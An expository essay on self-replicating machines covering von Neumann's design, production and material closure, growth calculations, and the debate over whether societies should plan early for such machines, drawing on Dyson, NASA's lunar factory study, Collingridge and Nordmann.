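# Societal planning for a future shared with self-replicating machines

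## What self-replicating machines are and how they grow

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine that makes working copies of itself from materials in its surroundings. The term also covers groups, such as a workshop whose tools can together build a second workshop even though no single tool can copy itself. Nobody has yet built a large physical replicator, though simpler versions exist in software and in laboratories. Writers have argued since the 1860s about what would happen if engineers succeeded, because machines that copy themselves could multiply as animals do. Some think societies should plan for that now, while others think planning can wait. Still others would ban the machines, or build them and adjust along the way. Which approach is sensible depends partly on what a replicator needs from outside, what it passes on to its copies, and how fast its numbers can rise.

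### What the surroundings supply

In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) define a self-reproducing machine as one that can manufacture a copy of itself, within a defined range of environments, after collecting and processing the raw materials. They also warn that no system is truly self-reproducing, because copying always requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which sketches a self-replicating factory for the Moon, quotes the mathematician John Kemeny making much the same point in 1955. If reproduction means creating an object out of nothing, Kemeny wrote, "then no machine can reproduce - but neither can a human being."

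Almost anything can count as a replicator if its environment does enough of the work. NASA's team imagined a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, add a falling domino in an array of standing dominoes, and a letter in a room full of photocopiers. In all these cases, nearly all the work happens outside the thing that multiplies. To separate such cases from serious ones, Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes comparing the complexity of the whole robot with that of each basic part, and asking how disordered the parts can be before copying fails. The fuse robot does badly on the comparison because one of its "parts" is nearly a whole robot. Theorists have still not settled on a definition. *Copying versus self-construction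 in cellular automata* (2026) calls the current notion "highly informal" and proposes one based on how information is exchanged within the system, to exclude patterns that the automaton's rules would copy anyway.

Whether a machine can replicate itself depends on the resources available to it. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) formalizes this by defining G(M, R) as the machines that a set of machines M produces from a set of resources R. The set M is self-replicating if G(M, R) = M for some R, provided that no machine is among the resources used to make it. For example, a robot might be able to replicate in a parts warehouse but not on a beach.

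According to Taylor and Dorin's *More Recent Developments*, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse introduced the term *Rahmen*, or frame, in 1967 for the environment in which a self-replicating system is viable. The frame includes every outside facility that takes the system's outputs or provides its inputs, which might be raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts or tools. Zuse judged a replicator's autonomy by how elaborate a frame it needed. He was happy to leave the control system in the frame. He conceded that people might then ask whether the machine was replicating itself at all, but he suspected that this design would be the most useful in practice.

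A self-replicating machine can be simpler if its environment provides more of what copying requires, but it can then multiply in fewer places. This matters to planners because anyone who controls something essential that the machine must get from its environment can stop the copying. If a machine needs only sunlight and ordinary soil, there is very little anyone can withhold.

### Von Neumann's scheme

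In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could copy itself, which answered an old objection that machine replication is impossible in principle. According to the objection, a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, and because the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Freitas and Merkle set out von Neumann's design in four parts. A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. A copier, B, duplicates any description. A controller, C, switches the other two on in turn. The fourth part is a tape that carries a description of A, B and C, written f(A + B + C).

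Copying then runs as follows:

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape symbol by symbol without interpreting it.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape as a set of instructions and builds a new A, B and C.
3. The controller joins the spare tape to the new machine and releases it.

There are now two (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) systems where there was one. The tape describes only A, B and C, and it doesn't need to describe itself because the copier duplicates it for the offspring. This avoids the regress. The copier doesn't need to interpret the tape, just as a clerk can photocopy a blueprint without being able to read it. The same tape is thus used twice, once as instructions and once as a pattern to copy. Biologists later found the same double use in living cells, where ribosomes do the constructing, DNA polymerases do the copying and DNA serves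 as the tape, although Freitas and Merkle caution that the match is incomplete.

The design also lets a replicator work as a factory. If someone adds a description of another machine, D, to the tape, every copy will come with a D attached. D can be anything the constructor can build, such as a loom or a rock crusher.

A fault in the body of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from copying itself, so the fault is not passed on. But the copier duplicates a fault on the tape along with everything else. If the fault is in the description of A, B or C, the offspring will usually be sterile. If it is in the description of D, the offspring has an altered D but can still copy itself, and all its descendants inherit the change. Once such machines compete for parts or space, natural selection can act on the differences between them.

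Von Neumann showed that self-replication is logically possible, but he did not work out how to build a self-replicating machine. In his first sketch, the machine was surrounded by ready-made parts. His only detailed design was set in an abstract grid, where the machine and its tape filled roughly 200,000 squares and the machine could make new parts from empty squares. Neither version dealt with fuel or wear.

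### Three kinds of replicator

Taylor and Dorin sort replicators by what their designers want from them. A *standard-replicator* makes faithful copies of itself and nothing else. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose built one out of wooden blocks in 1957. *From Idea to Reality* describes his setup, in which two types of block, A and B, lay loose in a channel. When Penrose shook the channel, the loose blocks collided but didn't link. When he included one linked A-B pair, the loose blocks that struck it tilted and hooked together into more A-B pairs. Starting with a B-A pair instead produced only B-A pairs.

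A *maker-replicator* manufactures other goods as well as copies of itself. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed an "artificial living plant" that would stand on a seashore and run on sunlight. It would extract materials from air, water and soil to make copies of itself and products worth harvesting.

An *evo-replicator* is a replicator whose copies vary and pass on their variations, so that the lineage can evolve. The best-known early example is Tierra, a software world that the ecologist Tom Ray built at the start of the 1990s. Short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processor time. Programs that copied themselves faster took over. Parasites also appeared. These were small programs that could not copy themselves alone and used their neighbours' code to do it.

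The categories overlap, and von Neumann's own design both manufactures and evolves, but planners still need to know which kind to expect. If a maker-replicator copies itself faithfully, safety tests of the original machine still apply a thousand generations later. The remaining questions are how many machines there should be, what they consume and who owns their output. An evo-replicator changes over generations, so safety results for a tested machine eventually stop applying to its descendants.

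The builders' aims also differ. Most people who work on maker-replicators regard evolution as a danger to design out; Moore already advised against it, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics." Researchers who work on evo-replicators want their machines to acquire abilities that nobody gave them. A rule against heritable variation would therefore hardly constrain factory designers, but it would end research on evo-replicators.

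The feasibility and risks of self-replicating machines also depend on their size and medium. Machines at human scale or larger would have to mine, refine and shape many materials, and they still exist only as concepts and prototypes. Molecular machines, which would assemble their copies from molecules, should be able to get energy and raw materials more easily, but a runaway population of them would be harder to guard against. Software replicators already exist as computer worms and in experiments like Tierra, and they can do physical harm only through the equipment they reach.

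### Production closure and material closure

Taylor and Dorin's *The Next Evolution* defines two properties that determine how far a physical machine can do without its frame. A system has *production closure* if it can make every one of its own parts. A robot workshop that can't make microchips lacks production closure, even if it sits on every ore it needs. A system has *material closure* if it can gather all the raw materials for its offspring from the place where it operates. A workshop that can make all its own parts still lacks material closure if it needs copper and the ground contains none. A machine also needs energy, which Taylor and Dorin treat either as a third closure or as an aspect of material closure. NASA's team added information as a requirement, because a factory that takes its orders from Earth is only partly self-replicating.

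Production closure is hard to achieve because fixing one gap in the design can open another. If the factory cannot make ball bearings, its designers add a bearing machine, and then the factory must be able to make that machine's parts. NASA's team proposed a test based on how many new parts are needed, on average, to produce each part. If the average is more than one, the list of parts never ends and closure is impossible. If it is less than one, the list converges. A design that starts with 1,000 parts settles at 2,000 if the average is one-half, and at 10,000 if it is nine-tenths. Near the threshold, small savings in complexity therefore shorten the list considerably. The world's industrial economy evidently passes the test, since its machines make all its machines, but it also includes billions of people. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

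Most of the processing needed for full material closure goes into the last few per cent. NASA's team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of itself. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms for a factory that used the 84 elements of American industry, and 45 for a design restricted to 18 elements. All the designs the team compared could reach 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. On these numbers, it is often sensible to stop at 90 or 95% and import the rest. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached a similar conclusion, with 4 to 10% of the mass still coming from Earth, mostly light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and precision instruments. Some designers would deliberately keep a gap as a safeguard, by withholding from the machine either its instructions (a broadcast architecture) or an essential ingredient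 (vitamin dependence).

### Growth, and what an import does to it

If every replicator goes on copying at a steady pace and none wears out, the population after a time *t* is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting number or mass and T is the doubling time. Take a hypothetical *seed*, the first set of equipment that people build and deliver, with a mass of 100 tonnes and a doubling time of one year. After 10 years it has doubled ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024 and gives about 102,000 tonnes. After 20 years the total is about 105 million tonnes.

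If each machine works alone on its own copy, the population doubles in the time one machine takes to copy itself. It doubles faster if all the machines work together on one copy at a time, because each new machine starts contributing sooner. NASA's team worked out both cases for a seed that could copy itself in a year, with a year's set-up beforehand. Cooperation would cut the doubling time from twelve months to a little over eight, and after ten working years there would be 12,367 machines instead of 512.

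Suppose that 4% of each copy, by mass, has to come from outside. The first copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, and the requirement doubles every year along with the population, reaching about 2,000 tonnes in the tenth year and 2.1 million in the twentieth. If suppliers can send only 100 tonnes a year, and nobody has stockpiled, growth stays exponential for five years. In the sixth year, the machines need 128 tonnes and get 100. From then on, they can add only 2,500 tonnes of new machinery a year, however many of them there are.

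| Years | Mass with unlimited imports (tonnes) | Imports needed in that year (tonnes) | Mass if imports stop at 100 tonnes a year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 15,700 |
| 15 | 3,276,800 | 65,536 | 28,200 |
| 20 | 104,857,600 | 2,097,152 | 40,700 |

After 20 years the two populations differ in size by a factor of more than 2,500, although only their delivery schedules are different. The limit depends on the imported share staying at 4%. If a redesign cut that share to 0.4%, the same 100 tonnes of imports would support 25,000 tonnes of new machinery a year, and if the share fell to zero, imports would no longer limit growth.

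Replicators with full closure still face other limits on growth. Machines packed together on a flat surface soon enclose one another, and some of NASA's participants calculated that growth would then slow from exponential to quadratic, although the team thought that transport channels through the factory could postpone this. The total area available also limits growth. About 3 billion of the team's seed units would cover the entire surface of the Moon. If the machines started from a single seed and doubled in number every year, they would cover about 1% of the surface after 25 years and all of it in year 32.

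## The case for planning before the machines exist

Growth on this scale led the physicist Freeman Dyson to urge people to think early about replicators. In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he imagined machines that would transform deserts on Earth and make other planets habitable, multiplying without human help once someone had started the first one. This looked like getting "something for nothing," and Dyson wondered whether it would upset the assumptions of economists and sociologists. He did not know the answer, but he expected the question to preoccupy people after 2000. "It is not too soon to begin thinking about it now," he wrote, in a passage that *More Recent Developments* reproduces.

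Dyson had already described the dangers in a 1972 lecture, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* (reprinted as Dyson, 2002). He imagined a single "egg machine" whose descendants grow into an industrial complex that can build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Such machines could end material scarcity in rich and poor countries alike if people used them wisely, but unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster." He suggested that people might strictly limit the machines on Earth and let corals and oysters gather minerals from the sea, accepting some inefficiency for a quieter environment. The machines would do the heavy work on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids. Dyson assumed that people would always control the machines' programs, so he worried about misuse rather than the machines escaping control.

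The NASA team that designed the lunar factory in 1980 wanted to build and study at the same time. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team recommended that NASA start work immediately on a small laboratory demonstration and have a factory running on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. The last recommendation was for more studies of the "social, political, military, and economic consequences," but none of the recommendations made construction wait for those studies. NASA did not take the project forward.

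In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) made a more urgent case. They predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years, whether or not scientists chose to study them. They thought the effects could exceed those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. "We must take steps now," they wrote, to shape how these organisms emerge. They admitted to being deliberately provocative. Besides wanting to protect people from machines, they thought humanity might be creating its own successors, and that rejecting them without deeper reflection would be "shallow anthropocentrism."

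Taylor and Dorin are calmer about timing but reach a similar conclusion. In *The Next Evolution* (2020), they concede that nobody has built the large machines that earlier writers feared. But research continues on every kind of replicator, and they conclude that sustained "thought, discussion and planning" is "therefore essential." Continuing research is not enough to justify that conclusion, since research continues on many things that nobody plans for. Replicators would be different because of some combination of their speed, the difficulty of getting rid of them, and the stakes, and these considerations don't all support the same kind of planning.

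### Reasons to start early

Replicators could multiply faster than institutions react. Suppose a government needs four years to get from the first complaints to a working law. Replicators that double every year will be sixteen times as numerous by then. Some enthusiasts have expected much faster growth. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes the inventor John Adolphus Etzler, who in 1833 based his financial forecasts on a tenfold increase in machines every year. At that rate, the population would grow 10,000-fold in four years.

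Fast growth is a good reason to have a response ready before anyone releases a replicator that can live off its surroundings, but a weaker reason to prepare decades ahead. If engineers have to spend twenty years on conspicuous, half-working prototypes, planners could start when the first ones appear and still finish in time. Dependence on imported parts could also slow the growth. The argument from speed therefore depends on how much warning people will get and how long a plan takes to prepare.

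A mistake might also be permanent. Farmer and Belin's main example is military. Governments have found it extremely hard to agree to dismantle nuclear weapons, even though those weapons stay where people put them. Farmer and Belin argue that with "self-reproducing war machines," governments might agree to disarm and then find that they can't. They wanted treaties to suppress such weapons before anyone built them.

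Taylor and Dorin compare evolving machines with invasive species. An invasive plant or animal shares its basic biochemistry with the life around it, but physical evo-replicators would have no ancestors in common with anything on Earth. *The Next Evolution* warns that even very simple ones could displace existing ecosystems by taking their materials, energy and space. The argument from permanence is strongest for large physical evo-replicators, which Taylor and Dorin think are the least likely kind to arrive soon. A factory that depends on imported microchips would be much easier to stop.

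A more practical reason to plan early is that safety features are easiest to add to the first design. Regulators are used to adding them late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) points out that millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. Regulation did catch up, partly because old cars wear out and factories replace them with cleaner models. An old replicator, however, makes more machines of the same old design. If the first design has no way to receive a stop signal, neither will any faithful copy, and the number of machines to find and alter will double with every generation.

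Some precautions might have no drawbacks if designers adopt them early enough. Freitas and Merkle note that a self-replicating factory can stay in a controlled setting and make products that don't replicate. A medical device that leaves copying to the factory would be safer, simpler and smaller than one that also had to reproduce inside a patient.

Ownership may also be easier to settle early. Before anyone delivers a seed, few people know whether they will be among its owners, so most people have reason to want a fair division. After twenty years of doubling, the owners could have an industrial economy to defend. Parson describes this happening with ordinary technologies, as economic and political interests become committed to their expansion before regulators arrive.

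Early agreement on ownership is probably easier to reach, because people with nothing at stake have little reason to fight over it. But they also have little reason to negotiate, and any agreement they reach may break down if something they thought worthless turns out to be worth a fortune.

Finally, the benefits could be very large. NASA's team expected "virtually cost-free expansion" of mining and manufacturing after the first investment. Etzler thought machines that made more machines could abolish the need for work and money within ten years. If anything like this is possible, society would lose a great deal if a bad introduction provoked a lasting ban, or if a good one came a generation late. The potential benefits are therefore a reason to plan, but also to worry about plans that would delay the machines.

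Etzler's own story shows what can go wrong when people commit too early. In 1844 he co-founded a society to build a settlement in Venezuela as a first step towards his mechanized paradise. The society attracted thousands of paying members and sent out more than 200 of them, at least 23 of whom died. Historians disagree about how much Etzler was to blame, according to Taylor, but the settlers risked far more by joining the scheme than they would have by discussing it.

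### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing that he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, firms have invested in the technology, other systems depend on it, and people have arranged their lives around it.

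People who want early planning rely on the late half of the dilemma. It should apply especially to replicators, because the machines raise the cost of changing course by copying themselves. Suppose that correcting a faulty design costs $1,000 per machine. Correcting 1,000 machines would cost $1 million. After ten doublings, it would cost about $1 billion, even if no company or government had tried to protect the faulty design.

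The history of self-replicating machines illustrates the case against planning early. When Moore proposed his seashore plant in 1956, a conscientious planner would have written rules about coastlines. By 1980 the leading proposal was a factory on the Moon, and in 1988 a self-copying program disrupted computers at American universities and laboratories. Those rules would have been useless in both cases. Although the planner would have been right that self-replicating machines deserved attention, they would have been wrong about nearly everything a rule has to specify.

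Collingridge wanted society to make decisions it could correct cheaply if they proved wrong, rather than try harder to forecast. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping alternatives available and choosing technologies that tolerate error. He also recommended considering *control cost*, the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He treated large units, long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure as warning signs that a technology was inflexible.

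Replicators fit these warning signs badly, even though the cost of controlling them could rise exponentially. A seed might be small and fairly cheap, and a population of small machines looks flexible compared with a nuclear power station. A broadcast architecture would keep the cost of control down, because one change to the transmitted instructions would reach every machine. Planners can ask for that property without knowing whether the machines will dig on the Moon or float in the sea. Collingridge's approach therefore allows some early planning despite his dilemma, provided the plan concerns how correctable the machines are and doesn't depend on predicting their effects.

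Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence against powerful interests. If self-replicating machines are decades away, many of the people they will affect are still children or haven't been born.

Parson thinks the dilemma is real but often less severe than it sounds. Environmental regulators, for example, can manage the risks of a new technology fairly well if it does harm in familiar ways, as when a new kind of factory emits heat and known chemicals. Regulators also have more control when a danger comes from research, because public agencies fund much of the work and a small community of scientists can discuss it in detail. Both conditions could hold for early maker-replicators. Their waste and their demand for ore and energy would be fairly easy to estimate, and the first ones would probably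 come from a few well-funded laboratories.

Other features of replicators match what Parson considers hard to manage. Competition from an evolving machine would be a new way for a technology to do harm. The effects on jobs and wealth would depend on how people and governments responded. Parson also warns that names that lump different technologies together can lead to rules that cover too much or too little. "Self-replicating machine" is such a name, covering everything from linked wooden blocks to a lunar factory. As a result, planners can already say useful things about the materials a factory would need, but much less about what its later generations might evolve into.

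### What the planning might be worth

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. The expected net value of planning is

V = p × L × s − C

where *p* is the chance that consequential replicators arrive in the period considered, *L* is the loss if they arrive and nobody has planned, *s* is the share of that loss that planning averts, and *C* is the cost of planning.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that self-replicating machines have a 1% chance of arriving within 50 years, that the loss without planning would be $10 trillion, and that planning would avert 1% of it. The expected loss averted is then 0.01 × $10 trillion × 0.01, or $1 billion. A planning programme at $2 million a year would cost $100 million over 50 years, which leaves an expected net gain of $900 million.

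| Assumption changed | Expected loss averted ($ million) | Net value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 |
| Chance of arrival is 0.1% | 100 | 0 |
| Loss is $1 trillion | 100 | 0 |
| Planning averts 0.1% of the loss | 100 | 0 |
| Planning costs $1 billion | 1,000 | 0 |
| Planning averts nothing | 0 | −100 |
| Planning makes the loss 1% larger | −1,000 | −1,100 |

A tenfold error in any one of the four inputs is enough to wipe out the gain, so the chance of arrival, the size of the loss and the share averted matter equally in the arithmetic. The chance and the loss might be much smaller than planners think, but only the share averted can be negative. A plan could increase the loss by directing attention to the wrong machine or persuading people that someone has dealt with the problem. The answer therefore depends most on whether planning works, which arguments about the probability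 of replicators may not address.

The case for starting now depends on how much more of the loss early planning would avert than planning that starts later. Suppose that a programme begun today would avert 1% of the loss, and one begun when the first serious prototype appears would avert 0.9%. The early start then adds only 0.1 percentage points, worth $100 million in expectation, and the extra years of work must cost less than that to be justified. If a design becomes hard to change soon after the first prototype, the late programme might avert almost nothing, and nearly the whole $1 billion would depend on starting early.

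The calculation also leaves out the delay between spending money and avoiding harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $230 million today. That is still more than the programme costs, but the margin is much smaller.

Very large losses cause a different problem, because anyone who enters human extinction as the loss in the formula, and assigns it a large enough value, can justify preparing for almost any danger with a probability above zero. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects more generally to ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. The formula can't resolve that objection, because someone has to supply a probability before using it.

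### Discussion, research and binding rules

People who call for planning may mean different activities. Dyson asked for thinking, NASA's team asked for studies, and Farmer and Belin wanted treaties. These activities require different amounts of knowledge, and the losses would also differ if the machines never arrived or turned out to be unlike what anyone expected.

The case for discussion is the strongest because even a small benefit would justify it. If occasional conferences, papers and public debates cost $1 million over the whole period, they would pay for themselves by averting one part in 100,000 of the loss, using the illustrative figures above. Nobody has to predict a particular design, and people can easily change their minds. Discussion also helps people work out which machines need which response. Someone who has learned to distinguish a factory that copies itself faithfully from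 a lineage of machines that evolves is less likely to regulate them identically.

Even so, it matters who takes part. Young white men wrote most of the early literature on replicators, and Taylor and Dorin suspect it has a dystopian bias. A small group can spend decades refining its own fears, and people who join later may mistake those fears for a survey of the possibilities.

Research costs more and must be chosen more carefully. Some of it would be useful for almost any design. *The Next Evolution* suggests using software replicators to test measures meant to stop physical ones from evolving. If a safeguard fails in software, engineers have reason to distrust it in a machine. Parson proposes another kind of research, disciplined speculation in which assessors trace possible routes to harm and ask "how might people want to use this capability?" This could help with ownership and military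 use, where the danger comes from what people do with a machine that works perfectly.

Research on one imagined design is less useful, because the design may never be built. Safety research can also speed up the machines' development, since an engineer who works out which missing part stops a factory from copying itself has also identified the next part to work on. Software experiments need containment too. Farmer and Belin were confident that evolving programs in a specialized simulation could not escape into the computer's operating system, but Taylor and Dorin point to Stuxnet, a computer worm believed to have damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as a sign that software can do physical harm. The case for research is therefore good, but it is strongest for questions about growth, control and heredity that would arise with any replicator.

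Binding rules have the weakest case at this stage because lawmakers would have to define what they cover, and theorists still disagree about what counts as self-replication. A broad definition could cover computer worms, brewer's yeast and a workshop that prints parts for its own printers. If the law covered only machines that make every one of their parts, a company could avoid it by importing screws. Parson reports that researchers easily got around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work, even though legislators could examine existing techniques in those fields.

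Rules can also cost far more than the salaries of the people who write them. Suppose, again for illustration, that replicators would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year and that a badly drafted law would delay them by one year. With a 1% chance of arrival, the expected cost of the delay is $10 billion. To break even, the law would have to avert 10% of the $10 trillion loss, ten times the share assumed for the whole planning programme.

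Parson thinks that regulators will sometimes have to act before they know exactly what to control, especially when a dangerous capability could spread to many people. His example is a gene-editing kit that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people have one, governments can do little about it. Replicators could be even harder to restrict, because anyone who has one could make another for a friend. But Parson thinks regulators who act early must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as they learn. According to Freitas and Merkle, Dyson thought a set of nanotechnology guidelines might be "a bit too cautious," but observed that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA.

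That is a reasonable defence of provisional rules, but it depends on someone being willing to relax them. A company that has already paid to comply may prefer to keep a rule that holds back its competitors. Early binding rules make most sense where a prohibition would sacrifice little and a mistake would be hard to reverse. Farmer and Belin's proposed treaties on self-reproducing weapons come closest to meeting both conditions. A narrow ban on such weapons would not restrict civilian factories, and governments could negotiate it before any army depended on them.

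## The case that planning now is premature

Arguments for early planning begin with the conditional claim that if someone builds a machine that copies itself, its numbers could grow faster than governments can respond. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) accepts that such claims can be true, but objects that people who use them tend to forget the "if." They begin preparing for a technology that may never exist and neglect existing ones.

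### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann criticizes reasoning that starts with a technology somebody might one day develop and ends with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. Partway through, the technology goes from being a possibility to being something society has to prepare for. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional."

One of Nordmann's examples is molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build products from the atoms up. According to Nordmann, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that urged early preparation, argued that if this were achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganize our economies. But that argument establishes only that economies would need reorganizing if molecular manufacturing existed. To show that anyone should start now, the group would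 also have to show that the technology is likely enough to warrant preparation, that preparing takes a long time, and that work done today would still be useful when the technology arrived.

In another example, the pattern creates strong moral pressure. If doctors could stop people ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Treating that possibility as already real turns the question into an accusation that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

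Nordmann's main target is human enhancement, meaning technologies that would remove people's physical and mental limits, such as brain implants that expand memory. He extends the pattern to molecular manufacturing, mind-reading devices and proposals to hold machines responsible for crimes. Applying it to self-replicating machines goes a step beyond Nordmann, but the arguments are often similar. Farmer and Belin at least support the step from "if" to "then" with a forecast, which readers can challenge. Taylor and Dorin cite only the fact that research continues. Dyson mostly avoids the problem because he only asked people to think about the machines.

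### What physics permits and what engineers can build

Nordmann thinks this sort of foresight rests on credulity. Something the laws of nature permit is physically possible, but it is technically possible only if people can make it. Forecasters often miss this distinction and assume that engineers will be able to build anything those laws permit.

Von Neumann showed that self-replicating machines are logically possible, and bacteria show that physical structures can copy themselves. Neither fact settles whether engineers could build a machine that mines ore, refines it, turns it into motors and microchips, and assembles them into another working machine. Anyone who cites bacteria as evidence that such a machine is coming makes the mistake Nordmann describes. Better evidence would be a workshop that makes a larger share of its own parts every few years.

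Nordmann is also suspicious of exponential curves. He discusses devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating, which had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. He quotes a suggestion in the draft minutes of a workshop that similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that picking out letters by effort of concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. People could make a similar mistake about self-replicating machines, because a population of them really could grow exponentially. But planners could not use its doubling time to estimate how long engineers will take to build the first machine.

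In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann objected that this reversed the burden of proof. People who wanted action on global warming had to produce evidence that it was real, and they did so without assuming any scientific breakthroughs. He thought people who want action on a hypothetical machine should have to meet the same standard.

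Bostrom's example has held up better than Nordmann's criticism of it, because artificial intelligence has advanced so far since 2007 that preparing for it early now looks sensible. One success doesn't vindicate speculation in general, since people remember the forecasts that came true. But calling a future incredible is also a forecast that can be wrong.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that preparing for an outcome can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely, if it is severe enough. The earlier formula for the value of planning uses the same reasoning. It also keeps the "if" explicit by including the chance of arrival as a number that anyone can dispute.

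Nobody knows how likely self-replicating machines are to arrive. A plan that would avert 1% of the earlier illustrative loss of $10 trillion would avert $10 billion in expected losses if the chance of arrival is one in ten, but only $100,000 if it is one in a million. A $100 million programme would be well worth funding at the first probability but not at the second. If planners can't narrow that range, their conclusion will just reflect the probability they guessed at the start.

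De Jong (2025) argues in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that a potentially catastrophic impact can justify studying a technology's consequences unusually early, but that there should still be some indication that the technology is feasible. This position falls between Nordmann's and Roache's, and it seems right for self-replicating machines. Nordmann's objection defeats the claim that society must prepare because the machines are coming, and it is a good reason to look for evidence of feasibility before spending heavily. It isn't a reason to avoid inexpensive preparation for a severe outcome, and it doesn't apply to computer worms, which already exist.

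### Whether the attention is better spent elsewhere

Nordmann's next objection would apply even if the forecasts were reasonable. He regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, so considering remote possibilities takes time away from current problems. In his view, talk of molecular manufacturing overshadowed the new materials that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, was actually producing. This was a serious omission, because new materials such as plastics were among the most important technical developments of the twentieth century.

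Nordmann and Rip (2009) argue in *Mind the gap revisited* that most work on the ethics of nanotechnology was too speculative and futuristic. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was falling behind the science. Six years later, nanotechnology ethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. But ethicists were discussing the privacy of people whose thoughts a machine could read, while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter patients' moods and even their personalities.

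Some ethicists had defended the futuristic work by saying that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores what else people could have done with the same effort. They add that worries about the most futuristic visions can make ordinary research in the same field look suspect. A panic about runaway factories, for example, might lead a government to restrict harmless industrial robots.

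They also point out that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, because serious discussion of a prediction makes it look more credible. An inventor raising money for a self-copying factory might welcome a government committee on its dangers. The article *On "not having a future"* similarly criticizes technology assessment, the field that advises governments on new technologies, for giving so much attention to the visions of a small elite, and its clearest example is nanotechnology.

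Nordmann and Rip show that there was a lot of futuristic work and name topics that received too little attention, but they don't measure how much attention the futuristic work took from those topics. Funders paid for ethics partly because nanotechnology was exciting, so if they had refused to support papers on mind-reading, they might have spent the money on more microscopes instead of the neglected topics. Still, the pattern seems to recur. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) warn in *From Nano to Quantum* that discussion of quantum technologies is again stressing novelty, which can lead to speculation and misdirected effort.

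Roache replies to the critics that people should work on whatever is most valuable, and that working on current problems is not automatically more valuable than working on future ones. Planners' time is still scarce, but on this view they have to compare particular uses of it.

On the illustrative figures used earlier, a $100 million planning programme averts $1 billion in expected losses, or $10 for every dollar spent. Suppose that spending the same money on defending computers against worms would avert $15 per dollar. The planning programme would still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but governments that chose it over worm defence would avert $500 million less in expected losses.

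The comparison looks different for a small planning programme. Far fewer people work on self-replicating machines than on defending computers against worms, and the first researchers in a neglected field may do the most useful work. Suppose the first $2 million of planning would avert $100 million in losses, or $50 per dollar, and the other $98 million would avert about $9 per dollar. A sensible government would spend $2 million on planning and the rest on defending against worms.

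The argument from scarcity is therefore a reason to limit planning, and it would become stronger if the field grew, but it is a poor reason for having no one work on the subject. The oversupply that Nordmann and Rip described was in nanotechnology, where ethicists had followed large research budgets, and self-replicating factories have never had budgets like that.

### Whether the questions make sense

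Nordmann's third, more philosophical objection is that some questions about a transformed future are unintelligible, because the people who ask them have no standpoint from which to judge the answers. A person can easily wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, but it is much harder to say what would make the human species as a whole better. Nordmann thinks nobody can say, for example, whether the species would be better off with more people like Gandhi, since people can't step outside human life to compare the alternatives.

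In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argues that living with a new technology changes people's values, so today's planners are being paternalistic if they judge the technology on those people's behalf. He originally made this argument about changes to human beings, but a later paper extends it to changes in society.

This objection doesn't rule out planning for most practical questions about self-replicating machines. A factory that copies itself on the Moon needn't change what people care about. Planners can ask how much ore it would use, who would own the second factory and who would pay if it damaged someone else's equipment, and they would understand the answers. The objection is much stronger against plans for an age of abundance. If machines made nearly everything, people might think about work, property and status in ways that nobody today can predict,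 so an economic constitution written for them now would probably be useless. Farmer and Belin's suggestion that humanity may be creating its own successors raises even harder questions, because it isn't clear whose values should count.

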